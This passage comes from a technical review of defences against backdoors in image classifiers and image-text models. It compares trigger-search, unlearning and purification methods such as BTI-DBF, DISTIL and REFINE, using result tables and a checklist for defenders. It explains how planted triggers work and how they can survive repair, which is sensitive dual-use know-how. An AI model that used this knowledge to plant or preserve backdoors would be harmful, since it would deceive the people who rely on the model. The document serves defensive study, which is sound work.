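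The usual alarm threshold is 95%, which does not suit every template. For LIRA, an attack that computes faint noise for each image, the average score was 75.0% on backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 15.8% on clean ones. These scores separate the two groups perfectly, but a defender who kept the 95% threshold would miss many of the backdoored models. The best value of λ is also unclear. The paper recommends 0.6 and defines d as a difference between probabilities, which would limit the smoothed score to 65%. The program probably uses the model's raw scores instead.

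DeBackdoor's main weakness is that it can miss a trigger for which the defender has no template. However, a new attack may also leave the model sensitive to a simpler trigger that the search can find. For example, LIRA adds different noise to each image, but DeBackdoor detected it with one fixed noise pattern.

### Learning the form from captured inputs

Cheng and colleagues assume that somebody has already caught an attack in progress and saved about ten images that carry the trigger. Their program, BEAGLE, splits each one into an estimate of the clean image and an estimate of the trigger. The first estimates are poor, but improving either one makes the other easier to improve, so the program alternates between them. A generative network trained on ordinary images helps restore the clean images.

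BEAGLE then describes each trigger in one of two mathematical forms, one for patches and one for whole-image transformations. It groups similar triggers and records the ranges of their coefficients. It uses these ranges to build a loss function for an existing trigger search. A defender can run that search on other models without any triggered images.

The table gives the share of models that each scanner classified correctly. Each column covers 20 backdoored and 20 clean models.

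| Scanner | Patch | Source-specific patch | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch search | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, filter search | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Captured triggers, applied directly | 60% | 55% | 83% | 80% | 58% |
| BEAGLE's scanners | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

The fourth row shows why BEAGLE needs to turn examples into ranges. A filter works much the same way in every attack, so a captured Nashville filter can be used to detect many other models backdoored with it. But patches differ in shape, colour and position from model to model, so a patch captured from one model is little better than a guess at the patch used in another.

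BEAGLE cannot build a scanner for an attack nobody has caught. Scans of public repositories have found no coordinated attack, so for now the captured images would have to come from researchers' own attacks.

### Changing features inside a frozen network

*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searches for triggers that alter the whole image, such as filters and warps. An encoder already trained on ImageNet turns an image into features, and a decoder, trained once, turns the features back into an image. With both held fixed, the search fits only two things for each suspect model: how to rescale the image's colours before encoding and how to transform the features before decoding.

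The transformation layer divides the features into a grid of regions and learns separate convolution kernels for each one. A kernel replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. Having separate kernels solves the problem with the Toaster filter, because the centre can turn orange while the edges become lighter.

To show what such a layer can express, Tao and colleagues work through a simplified case with a 2 × 2 kernel and no activation functions. A pixel x₀ with neighbours x₁, x₂ and x₃ becomes

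u₀x₀ + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃.

Setting u₀ to 1.2 and the other weights to 0 raises the pixel's value by 20%. Setting u₁ to 1 and the others to 0 gives each pixel the value of the one on its right, so the content moves one pixel to the left. Different weights in different regions can approximate a warp. A patch requires new colours that do not depend on the old ones, and Tao and colleagues leave patches out of DECK's scope.

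The loss combines the cross-entropy for the target label with four terms that keep the image looking natural. They limit changes to its structure (through SSIM) and features, discourage abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and keep the colours in their usual range. As printed, the formula adds the SSIM score to the loss, which would reward images that look different from the original, so a reimplementation should subtract it.

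DECK finds strong triggers in models that nobody has attacked. In one ImageNet model from a public repository, it found a change of colour tone that made the model label 96% of images of a fish as a bird. The distance between altered and original images does not separate such natural triggers from planted ones either. In examples with the Gotham and Nashville filters, most planted triggers changed the image's features at least as much as the natural ones did.

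DECK is therefore a poor detector by itself, and Tao and colleagues use its triggers to retrain models instead. They suggest that if suppliers did this before release, strong natural triggers would become rare and a planted one would stand out.

### Free generators with limits on features

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF each use a single U-Net that can change the image freely, and they place most of their restrictions on the inspected model's internal activations.

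In FeatureRE, Wang and colleagues assume that a trigger drives certain features to nearly the same values whatever the picture shows. The search trains a U-Net F as the trigger function, together with a feature mask m′ that selects those features. As in UNICORN, h computes the model's features and g turns them into a label. The search minimizes

ℓ(g((1 − m′)h(x) + m′t′), y),

where t′ is the average of h(F(x)) over the clean images. It thus overwrites the selected features of a clean image with the average values from triggered images and asks whether the model returns the target label.

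Limits apply to the size of m′, the difference between F(x) and x, and the spread of the selected features across triggered images. The last limit matters because a feature's average doesn't show how much it varies between images. If one feature has the values 4, 5 and 6 on three triggered images and another has 0, 5 and 10, both average 5, but their standard deviations are 0.8 and 4.1. The second feature is therefore much more likely to break the limit. UNICORN doesn't limit this spread, and it combines each triggered image's own features with those of another image.

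FeatureRE flags a model when overwriting the features produces the target label more than 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93%. The published algorithm loops over pairs of source and target labels, which suits source-specific backdoors but requires 90 searches for ten labels. FeatureRE's main weaknesses are that it is slow and that it assumes triggered images share similar values for a few features, which an attacker can train a model to violate.

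In BTI-DBF, Xu and colleagues turn the problem around. The defender has no triggered images but does have normal ones, so the search first learns which features the model needs for normal images and treats the rest as suspicious. It learns a mask b, with values near 1 for normal features, by minimizing

ℓ(g(b h(x)), c) − ℓ(g((1 − b)h(x)), c),

where c is the image's correct label. The first term rewards a mask whose features are enough to classify the image correctly. The second rewards it for leaving behind features that give the wrong answer.

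A U-Net G then learns to create triggered images by minimizing

‖b(h(x) − h(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − b)(h(x) − h(G(x)))‖,

with a limit on the difference between x and G(x). It keeps the normal features as they were and changes the suspicious ones as much as possible. Neither formula contains a target label, so one search covers the whole model, whether it has ten labels or 200. The defender learns the target afterwards from the label that the model gives to most of the altered images.

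### The flaw in BTI-DBF and its repair

In the BAN paper, Xu and colleagues point out that nothing limits the size of b. The mask can become all ones, which keeps every feature and leaves none for the second term.

A rough calculation shows when this is the better solution. With a mask of ones, the first loss is the model's ordinary loss on clean images, say 0.05. For the second loss, the last layer receives only zeros, so the model makes nearly the same guess for every image, with a loss of about 2.30 for ten labels. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives about −2.25. A real separation is better only if the suspicious features mislead the model badly enough to bring the result below −2.25.

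The losses that the BAN team measured with a penalty on the mask suggest that patches fail this test. For a patch, the loss was 0.21 on the kept features and only 0.26 on the suspicious features left over, and subtracting the second from the first gives a total of −0.05. For quantization, the losses were 0.09 and 2.80, and the total of −2.71 is better than the total for the mask of ones.

Once b contains only ones, the second stage fails too. No suspicious features remain for G to change, so the formula reaches its minimum when G returns the image untouched. The search then finds no trigger, even in a backdoored model. A short run may stop before the mask fills with ones, which could be why the problem did not appear in BTI-DBF's own tests.

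The corrected version adds a penalty on mask size, λ|b|, to the first formula. With this change, detection of blended triggers rose from 0 of 20 models to all 20, but the method is still sensitive to the value of λ.

BAN uses the same kind of mask but does not search for a trigger. It multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor slightly above or below 1, choosing the factors that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors spread over many labels in a clean model but tend to collect at the target label in a backdoored one, because the connections that serve the backdoor all lead there. BAN then uses the mask to keep only the suspicious features, which strengthens the effect. Without the mask, results varied widely between runs.

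Xu and colleagues report that BAN is 5.11 times as fast as BTI-DBF on 200 ImageNet classes. BAN identifies the suspect label but does not show what the trigger looks like.

### Staying close to realistic images

A diffusion model creates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, use one to look for triggers. At each of 50 steps, they push the picture in the direction that raises

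log(f_target/f_source),

the suspect model's preference for a target label over a source label. The diffusion model has learned to make realistic images, so it resists the fine noise that pixel searches often produce. Random noise added at every step also discourages fragile adversarial patterns.

The finished picture is the candidate trigger. To score it, the program adds it to images of the source class and computes the average probability of the target label minus the average probability of the source label. The program then uses the highest score over all pairs of labels to judge whether the model is suspect. The search needs no clean images, but the scoring does.

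Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL with 11 other detectors. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of DISTIL and three other detectors. K-Arm searches for pixel patterns, and Wang and colleagues recommend its scheduler for UNICORN. The models in TrojAI round 0 have five classes, while those in round 11 have up to 130 classes and up to four triggers each. Some of the round 11 triggers work only in a certain place or on a certain colour or texture.

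| Models | DISTIL | BTI-DBF | UNICORN | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94.9 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 84.4 | 86.8 | 65.3 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware pattern | 93.2 | 79.2 | 73.1 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-10, quantization | 88.7 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 55.4 |
| TrojAI round 0 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 72.4 | 91.3 |
| TrojAI round 11 | 80.4 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 61.7 |

(The paper calls these figures accuracies, but its supplement lists the same DISTIL values for the TrojAI rounds as areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a score ranks backdoored models above clean ones at any threshold.)

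DISTIL's advantage is largest in round 11. K-Arm did better than DISTIL in rounds 0, 1 and 3, so the newer search is not always the right choice for patches. BTI-DBF did slightly better on warps. DISTIL adds the same picture to every image, so it can only approximate a warp.

The diffusion model seems to contribute most of the gain. When Mirzaei and colleagues optimized pixels directly instead, the round 11 score fell to 57.4. Tuning also matters. They chose the settings using models from TrojAI's training sets, and with fixed settings the round 11 score was 73.3. A defender with no reference models should expect a score closer to 73.3.

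Searching every pair of labels takes an average of 14.4 hours per model in round 11 on an RTX A5000 card, according to the supplement to *DISTIL* (2025). A fast version takes 0.2 hours because it tests each target label with only one source class, the one whose features are least like the target's. Its scores were 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than the full search's in tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, although they describe it as equally accurate.

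Single-image inversion, which Sun proposed, is another option for a defender with almost no data. It adds random noise to one clean image many times and follows the model's averaged response, which favours strong, simple patterns. According to the *DISTIL* supplement, the method works poorly on warps, filters and other non-patch triggers.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP and similar models turn images and captions into vectors and measure how well the two match, so a user can classify pictures with any set of descriptions instead of a fixed list of labels. A backdoor in such a model might make every triggered image match a text about mushrooms. Because the target could be any text, a search cannot try every possibility.

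*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026) identifies the target before searching for the trigger. It first computes one faint perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without steering the errors toward any particular description. It then compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation, and takes the description whose share of the predictions rises most as the suspected target. For example, if "mushroom" rose from 1% to 60% of predictions and no other description gained more than 5 percentage points, the search would choose "mushroom".

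In an example with the BadCLIP attack, perturbed pictures from ten categories matched the target text with scores of 20.7 to 22.3. In the nine categories other than the target, no perturbed picture scored above 11.0 with the text for its own category.

Sun and colleagues also give a proof that the perturbation leads to the target. The proof assumes that the backdoor has made one direction in the space of image vectors the easiest way to cause errors, so it does not cover a backdoor that is harder to exploit than the model's natural weaknesses.

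Once the target is known, InverTune searches for a mask and pattern, which it blends into the image as Neural Cleanse does. Its loss has four terms, which pull the altered image towards the target text, keep its vector close to the original image's, keep the SSIM between the two images high, and keep the mask small. One search is enough, but the blend cannot reproduce a warp or most filters. The defender also needs far more data than for UNICORN. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet images, and most of their tests used mushroom as the target.

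### Choosing a search

The table compares how the searches work. "Pairs" means one search for each combination of source and target label.

| Search | What it learns | What restricts it | Searches per model | Triggers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | Two U-Nets, a mask and a pattern | Limits on image change, mask size and features | One per label | Patches, filters and warps |
| ABS filter search | Coefficients of a linear layer | The linear form and the suspect neurons | Pairs | Filters that act evenly across the image |
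| DeBackdoor | The numbers in a template | The template | One per label and template | Any family with a template |
| BEAGLE | A trigger in the form of captured ones | The ranges seen in captured triggers | Depends on the search it adapts | Attacks that somebody has caught |
| DECK | Kernels for each region | A frozen encoder and decoder | Pairs | Filters, warps and overlays |
| FeatureRE | A U-Net and a feature mask | Agreement between triggered images | Pairs, or one per label | Filters and warps |
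| BTI-DBF | A feature mask and a U-Net | Unchanged normal features | One | Most kinds, if the mask has a penalty |
| DISTIL | A picture | A diffusion model | Pairs, or one per label | Patches and patterns added to the image |
| InverTune | A mask and a pattern | Small mask and high SSIM | One | Patches and overlays in image–text models |

No published test compares all of these methods on the same models, and most results come from each method's own designers. Scores also differ from one team's tests to another's, as BTI-DBF's did.

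The choice depends first on the number of classes. UNICORN is practical for ten classes but slow for 200, and searches over pairs of classes become impractical sooner as the number grows. If the defender has no idea what the trigger might be, it makes sense to run two searches with different weaknesses, such as Neural Cleanse for patches and BTI-DBF for more complicated triggers. Running both catches more backdoors but also produces the false alarms of both.

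The decision table below is a judgement based on the evidence so far. Every option in it works better if you use clean reference models to set the threshold.

| Classes | Clean images | Suspected trigger | Tolerance for false alarms | Start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 50 | Ten per class | Patch | Low | Neural Cleanse | Misses filters and warps |
| Up to about 50 | Ten per class | Filter, warp or other fixed transformation | High, or reference models available | UNICORN | Flags clean models |
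| Up to about 50 | About 32, with no access to the weights | A known family | Low | DeBackdoor | Misses triggers without a template |
| Any number | 1% to 5% of the training set | Sample-specific or unknown | Low | BTI-DBF with a mask penalty, or BAN | Results depend on the penalty |
| Ten or fewer | A few per class | Source-specific or all-to-all | Moderate | DISTIL over all pairs | Slow, and needs tuning |
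| 100 or more | A few per class | Patch, possibly with conditions | Moderate | The fast version of DISTIL | Less accurate than the full search |
| Any number | One | Patch | High | Single-image inversion | Misses most other triggers |
| Any number | About 100, plus ten captured attack images | The captured kind | Low | BEAGLE | Misses new kinds of attack |
| No fixed list | Tens of thousands | Patch or overlay in an image–text model | Moderate | InverTune | Little evidence on detection alone |
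| Up to about 50 | 5% of the training set | Filter or warp, in a model the defender will retrain anyway | High | DECK | Cannot tell natural triggers from planted ones |

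## Repairing a model with the recovered transformation

A defender who wants to keep a flagged model can use the recovered trigger in two ways. Unlearning fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels, so that the trigger stops working. Purification leaves the model unchanged and trains a second network to remove the trigger from each input before it reaches the model.

Wang and colleagues name repair as a use of trigger inversion, but their UNICORN paper reports no repair experiment. Most of the evidence on repair comes from BTI-DBF, whose generator G, like UNICORN's trigger function F, is a learned map from clean images to triggered ones. A later paper tests UNICORN itself, but only for purification.

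### Unlearning

In the BTI-DBF paper, Xu and colleagues freeze G and adjust the model's weights to minimize

ℓ(f(x), c) + ℓ(f(G(x)), c) + ‖h(x) − h(G(x))‖,

where c is the image's correct label. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second trains the model to label triggered images correctly, and the third pulls the features of each triggered image towards those of its clean version.

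The procedure repeats the following steps five times, using 5% of the training set.

1. Learn the mask that separates normal features from suspicious ones (20 iterations).
2. Train G to produce triggered images (30 iterations).
3. Freeze G and fine-tune the model with the loss above (20 iterations).
4. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model.

The repetition matters because one round often leaves much of the backdoor in place. After one round on CIFAR-10, a planted patch trigger still worked on 21.54% of images, a blended overlay on 31.79% and quantization on 42.31%. After five rounds, the rates were 1.36%, 7.92% and 5.02%.

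Unlearning also depends on the quality of the recovered trigger. When Xu and colleagues skipped the feature mask, the patch attack still succeeded 35.08% of the time after unlearning, and the quantization attack succeeded 84.44% of the time.

A defender could use UNICORN instead by replacing G(x) with F(x). Unlike UNICORN's search, unlearning needs a correct label for each image. UNICORN often identifies the wrong target label for some attacks, so it is safer to unlearn the trigger for every label it flags. At two minutes per label, five full scans of a ten-label model would take about 100 minutes, plus the time for fine-tuning.

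### Purification

Purification trains a network R to approximate the inverse of G. The model stays frozen, and R minimizes the sum of two losses. For triggered images, the loss is

ℓ(f(R(G(x))), c) + ‖h(x) − h(R(G(x)))‖ + ‖x − R(G(x))‖.

The other loss has the same three terms with R(x) in place of R(G(x)), so that R learns to leave clean images unchanged. Without this loss, clean accuracy fell sharply in a test with a patch trigger.

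This procedure also runs for five rounds. From the second round on, G's loss uses the features of R(G(x)), so G searches for triggers that the purifier R does not yet remove, and R then learns to remove them. The extra rounds cut the success rate of a patch from 16.27% to 1.23%.

Arithmetic can replace a purifier for UNICORN's formula only where the blend is partial and the defender knows which images carry the trigger. If a trigger blends an image with mid-grey using a mask of 0.2, a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 restores 0.9. Applied to a clean image, the same calculation changes a pixel of 0.9 to 1.0. Where the mask is 1, the original value is lost and a network has to estimate it.

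Both methods reduce accuracy on clean images. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, unlearning lowered it by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points and purification by 2.5 to 5.4. Purification also requires running an extra network on every input.

A purifier can also detect triggered images, because the model's label for such an image usually changes when R removes the trigger. For the patch, Xu and colleagues detected 99.0% of triggered images this way, and 93.3% of the images they flagged were triggered. If half the test images were triggered, about 7% of the clean ones were wrongly flagged. At that rate, in a service where one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, only about 1.4% of flagged inputs would be triggered.

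### A second team's results

Xu and colleagues, a separate team that developed BAN, repeated the unlearning test on their own ResNet18 models and added a baseline that the BTI-DBF paper lacks, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. BAN's own repair uses no trigger. It fine-tunes the model to give correct labels even when its weights are altered by small changes chosen to cause errors. The table gives the planted trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10.

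| Attack | BTI-DBF, own test | BTI-DBF, BAN team's test | Ordinary fine-tuning | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.36% | 13.12% | 87.81% | 1.97% |
| Blended noise | 7.92% | 100.00% | 99.99% | 4.10% |
| Warp | 0.94% | 4.89% | 1.10% | 0.91% |
| Input-aware pattern | 1.22% | 1.59% | 0.46% | 1.48% |
| Quantization | 5.02% | 2.73% | 4.46% | 2.58% |

The BTI-DBF paper used a 2 × 2 patch and 10% noise in its attacks, while the BAN paper used a 3 × 3 patch and 20% noise. The BTI-DBF models were trained for 300 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1, and the BAN models for 200 epochs with a starting rate of 0.01. BAN's stronger noise overlay may have been harder to remove.

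The complete failure on blended noise is more likely due to BTI-DBF having no penalty on its feature mask. Without that penalty, G can end up returning every image unchanged. The unlearning loss then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning, which also failed. The BAN paper does not report a repair with the corrected mask.

For the warp and the input-aware pattern, ordinary fine-tuning worked at least as well as unlearning, so a low success rate after repair does not prove that the recovered trigger helped. The patch provides better evidence, because unlearning reduced the success rate to 13.12%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 87.81%.

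The benefit did not carry over to a Swin transformer, a different type of image classifier. The patch worked 97.43% of the time before repair, 44.07% after ordinary fine-tuning and 99.99% after BTI-DBF's unlearning. The BTI-DBF paper had reported 5.65% on another transformer, ViT.

Unlearning can also greatly reduce clean accuracy on larger datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it lowered the clean accuracy of a model with a warp backdoor from 58.32% to 39.49%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 51.53%.

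The BTI-DBF and BAN teams got similar results on all-to-all attacks, where a generator that needs no target label has an advantage. After unlearning, an all-to-all warping attack succeeded 1.04% of the time in the BTI-DBF team's test and 1.72% in the BAN team's.

### Why the planted trigger can survive

A recovered trigger that works may be a rough copy of the planted one, a different change that activates the same features, or an ordinary weakness unrelated to the backdoor. Unlearning an ordinary weakness may leave the backdoor untouched.

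Even when both triggers activate the same features, unlearning one may not disable the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts airplane when the evidence for that class exceeds 6, and that the last layer computes this evidence by multiplying one feature by 2. The planted patch raises the feature by 5, which gives 10, and the recovered overlay raises it by 4, which gives 8, so either trigger produces the airplane prediction.

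Fine-tuning could halve the last layer's weight, so that the patch gives 5, the overlay gives 4, and both triggers fail. It could instead change the earlier layers so that the overlay raises the feature by only 1. The overlay would then give 2 and fail, but the patch would still give 10. BTI-DBF's third term favours this worse repair because it rewards keeping the overlay's features close to the clean image's.

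Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this problem is general. They describe a backdoor as a region R_y in the model's feature space, and first define it as some part of the features that lead to the target label y:

R_y ⊆ {z : g(z) = y}.

Any change to the image that moves its features into this region is an alternative trigger. The paper later replaces ⊆ with =, which makes the region much less specific. The region then includes the features of ordinary airplane photographs, and a clean model has such a region for every label.

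To search for alternative triggers, they average the features of clean images and of images with the planted trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a backdoor direction d. For each image, they then look for a small change that maximizes

−ℓ(f(x′), y) + β⟨h(x′), d⟩.

The first term pushes the image towards the target label, and the second pushes its features along d. In a test with 100 images on a model with a patch backdoor, moving the features along d raised the target label's average probability from about 7% to nearly 100%. So moving along d affects the model's answer as the planted trigger does.

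They ran this search on ResNet18 models repaired with either BAN's method or NAD, which fine-tunes a model to match the internal attention maps of a clean one.

| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended overlay | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
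| Input-aware pattern | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues also gave the defender the real trigger, which is the best case for unlearning. Five epochs of fine-tuning cut the trigger's success rate to about chance for every attack except the input-aware pattern. Alternative triggers often kept working, including some computed before the repair. Unlearning the alternatives was even less effective. On CIFAR-10, the patch model still assigned the target label to 97.70% of images carrying the kind of change it had just trained on.

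These experiments show that small changes can still force the target label after a repair, but not that the changes use what is left of the backdoor. In the patch model, an ordinary targeted attack without the backdoor direction succeeded on 98.18% of images while changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Such attacks usually succeed on undefended clean classifiers too. Abad and colleagues found that the planted triggers had almost no effect on clean models, but they did not report running their own search on those models. Without that control, the 63% to 87% in the table could mostly reflect ordinary vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

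The alternatives are also less convenient for an attacker than a normal trigger, because the search uses the model's gradients to compute a new change for each image. An attacker with access to the gradients can often fool even a clean model.

BTI-DBF's result after one round is the stronger warning for defenders, because the planted trigger still worked after the model had unlearned a recovered one.

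### Defence without inversion

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that a purifier should not depend on a recovered trigger. If the search returns an adversarial change instead of the backdoor, the purifier may learn to damage normal content and leave the real trigger in place.

The simplest alternative is to alter every input, for example by shrinking it or redrawing parts of it. But light changes leave the trigger working and heavy ones ruin the picture. Chen and colleagues blame this on the requirement that the model's labels keep their meaning. They prove that the average change in the model's output is at most

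2α√K · W₁,

where K is the number of classes, W₁ measures how far the processing moves the distribution of features, and α depends on the data. If the features hardly move, the answer on a triggered image hardly changes. The result is only an upper limit, so moving the features further does not guarantee a correct answer.

REFINE places a U-Net in front of the frozen model and shuffles the model's output labels. If the shuffle turns ship into dog, the U-Net must redraw each photograph of a dog as something the model labels ship, and the shuffle then changes that label to dog. The U-Net trains on unlabelled images, with the model's original predictions as labels, and an additional loss keeps redrawn images of the same class similar. The U-Net does not have to preserve the original image, so it can make changes large enough to destroy the trigger.

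The comparison includes purifiers built from UNICORN's triggers. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.40% | 22.96% | 5.60% | 0.78% |
| Blended overlay | 89.47% | 53.46% | 61.52% | 1.73% |
| Warp | 6.24% | 6.67% | 4.37% | 0.97% |
| Rotation | 5.88% | 0.87% | 4.80% | 1.21% |
| Clean-label attack | 38.66% | 1.89% | 88.92% | 0.80% |

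UNICORN's purifier removed the warp and the rotation but left the overlay working on more than half of the images. It also reduced clean accuracy, from 92.48% to 74.99% for the rotation. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rates after purification were still 88.90% for the patch, 98.00% for the overlay and 94.86% for the warp. REFINE's rates on the same subset were all below 3%, with little or no loss of accuracy for most attacks.

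REFINE reports 61.52% for BTI-DBF on the overlay, while BTI-DBF's own paper reports 1.00%. Rivalry is less likely than usual to explain the difference, because three of REFINE's authors also worked on BTI-DBF.

However, REFINE's low attack success rates may understate how often triggers still work. Suppose the attacker's target is airplane and the shuffle turns airplane into frog. If a trigger passes through the U-Net intact, the model still predicts airplane and the user receives frog. The attack success rate counts only cases where the user receives airplane, so it would be 0% even though the trigger controlled every prediction.

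Chen and colleagues found that removing the shuffle raised the patch's success rate from 0.68% to 70.76%. They take this as evidence that the shuffle lets the U-Net destroy triggers, but the success rate with the shuffle would also be low if the trigger survived and its output were relabelled. The share of triggered images that receive their correct label would show which explanation is right, but the main results do not include it.

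Inversion can also identify the suspected target, and unlearning changes the model itself, which are advantages this comparison leaves out. REFINE leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who copies the model without its U-Net and shuffle gets the backdoor. The argument for REFINE is stronger when the defender cannot change the weights, which is the situation Chen and colleagues assume.

### Checks after the repair

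A defender who has only the suspect model cannot measure the success rate of the planted trigger. The following checks provide indirect evidence.

1. Rehearse the repair on models with known backdoors. Use the suspect's architecture, plant several kinds of trigger, and repair each model using only what the search recovers. Then test the real triggers.
2. Run ordinary fine-tuning on the same models with the same images and number of steps. If it works equally well, the recovered trigger has added nothing.
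3. Test the recovered trigger on images that neither the search nor the repair used, leaving out the target class. If it fails on all 90 such images, its true success rate is probably below about 3%. A high rate means that the repair failed, but a low one says little about the planted trigger.
4. Search the repaired model again from new random starting points, and also with a different method. Compare the results with clean reference models that have had the same fine-tuning.
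5. Run small targeted attacks towards every label, on both the repaired model and the references. The old target should be no easier to reach than it is in the references. This supplies the control missing from the experiments on alternative triggers.
6. Measure clean accuracy for each class as well as overall. With 100 test images and an accuracy of 92%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so a typical loss from repair could go unnoticed. With 1,000 images it is 0.9.
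7. For a purifier, count how many triggered images receive their correct label. Counting only those that avoid the attacker's label can hide a trigger that still works.

If planted triggers still work after the rehearsals, or the old target is still unusually easy to reach, it is safer to replace the model with one trained on trusted data.
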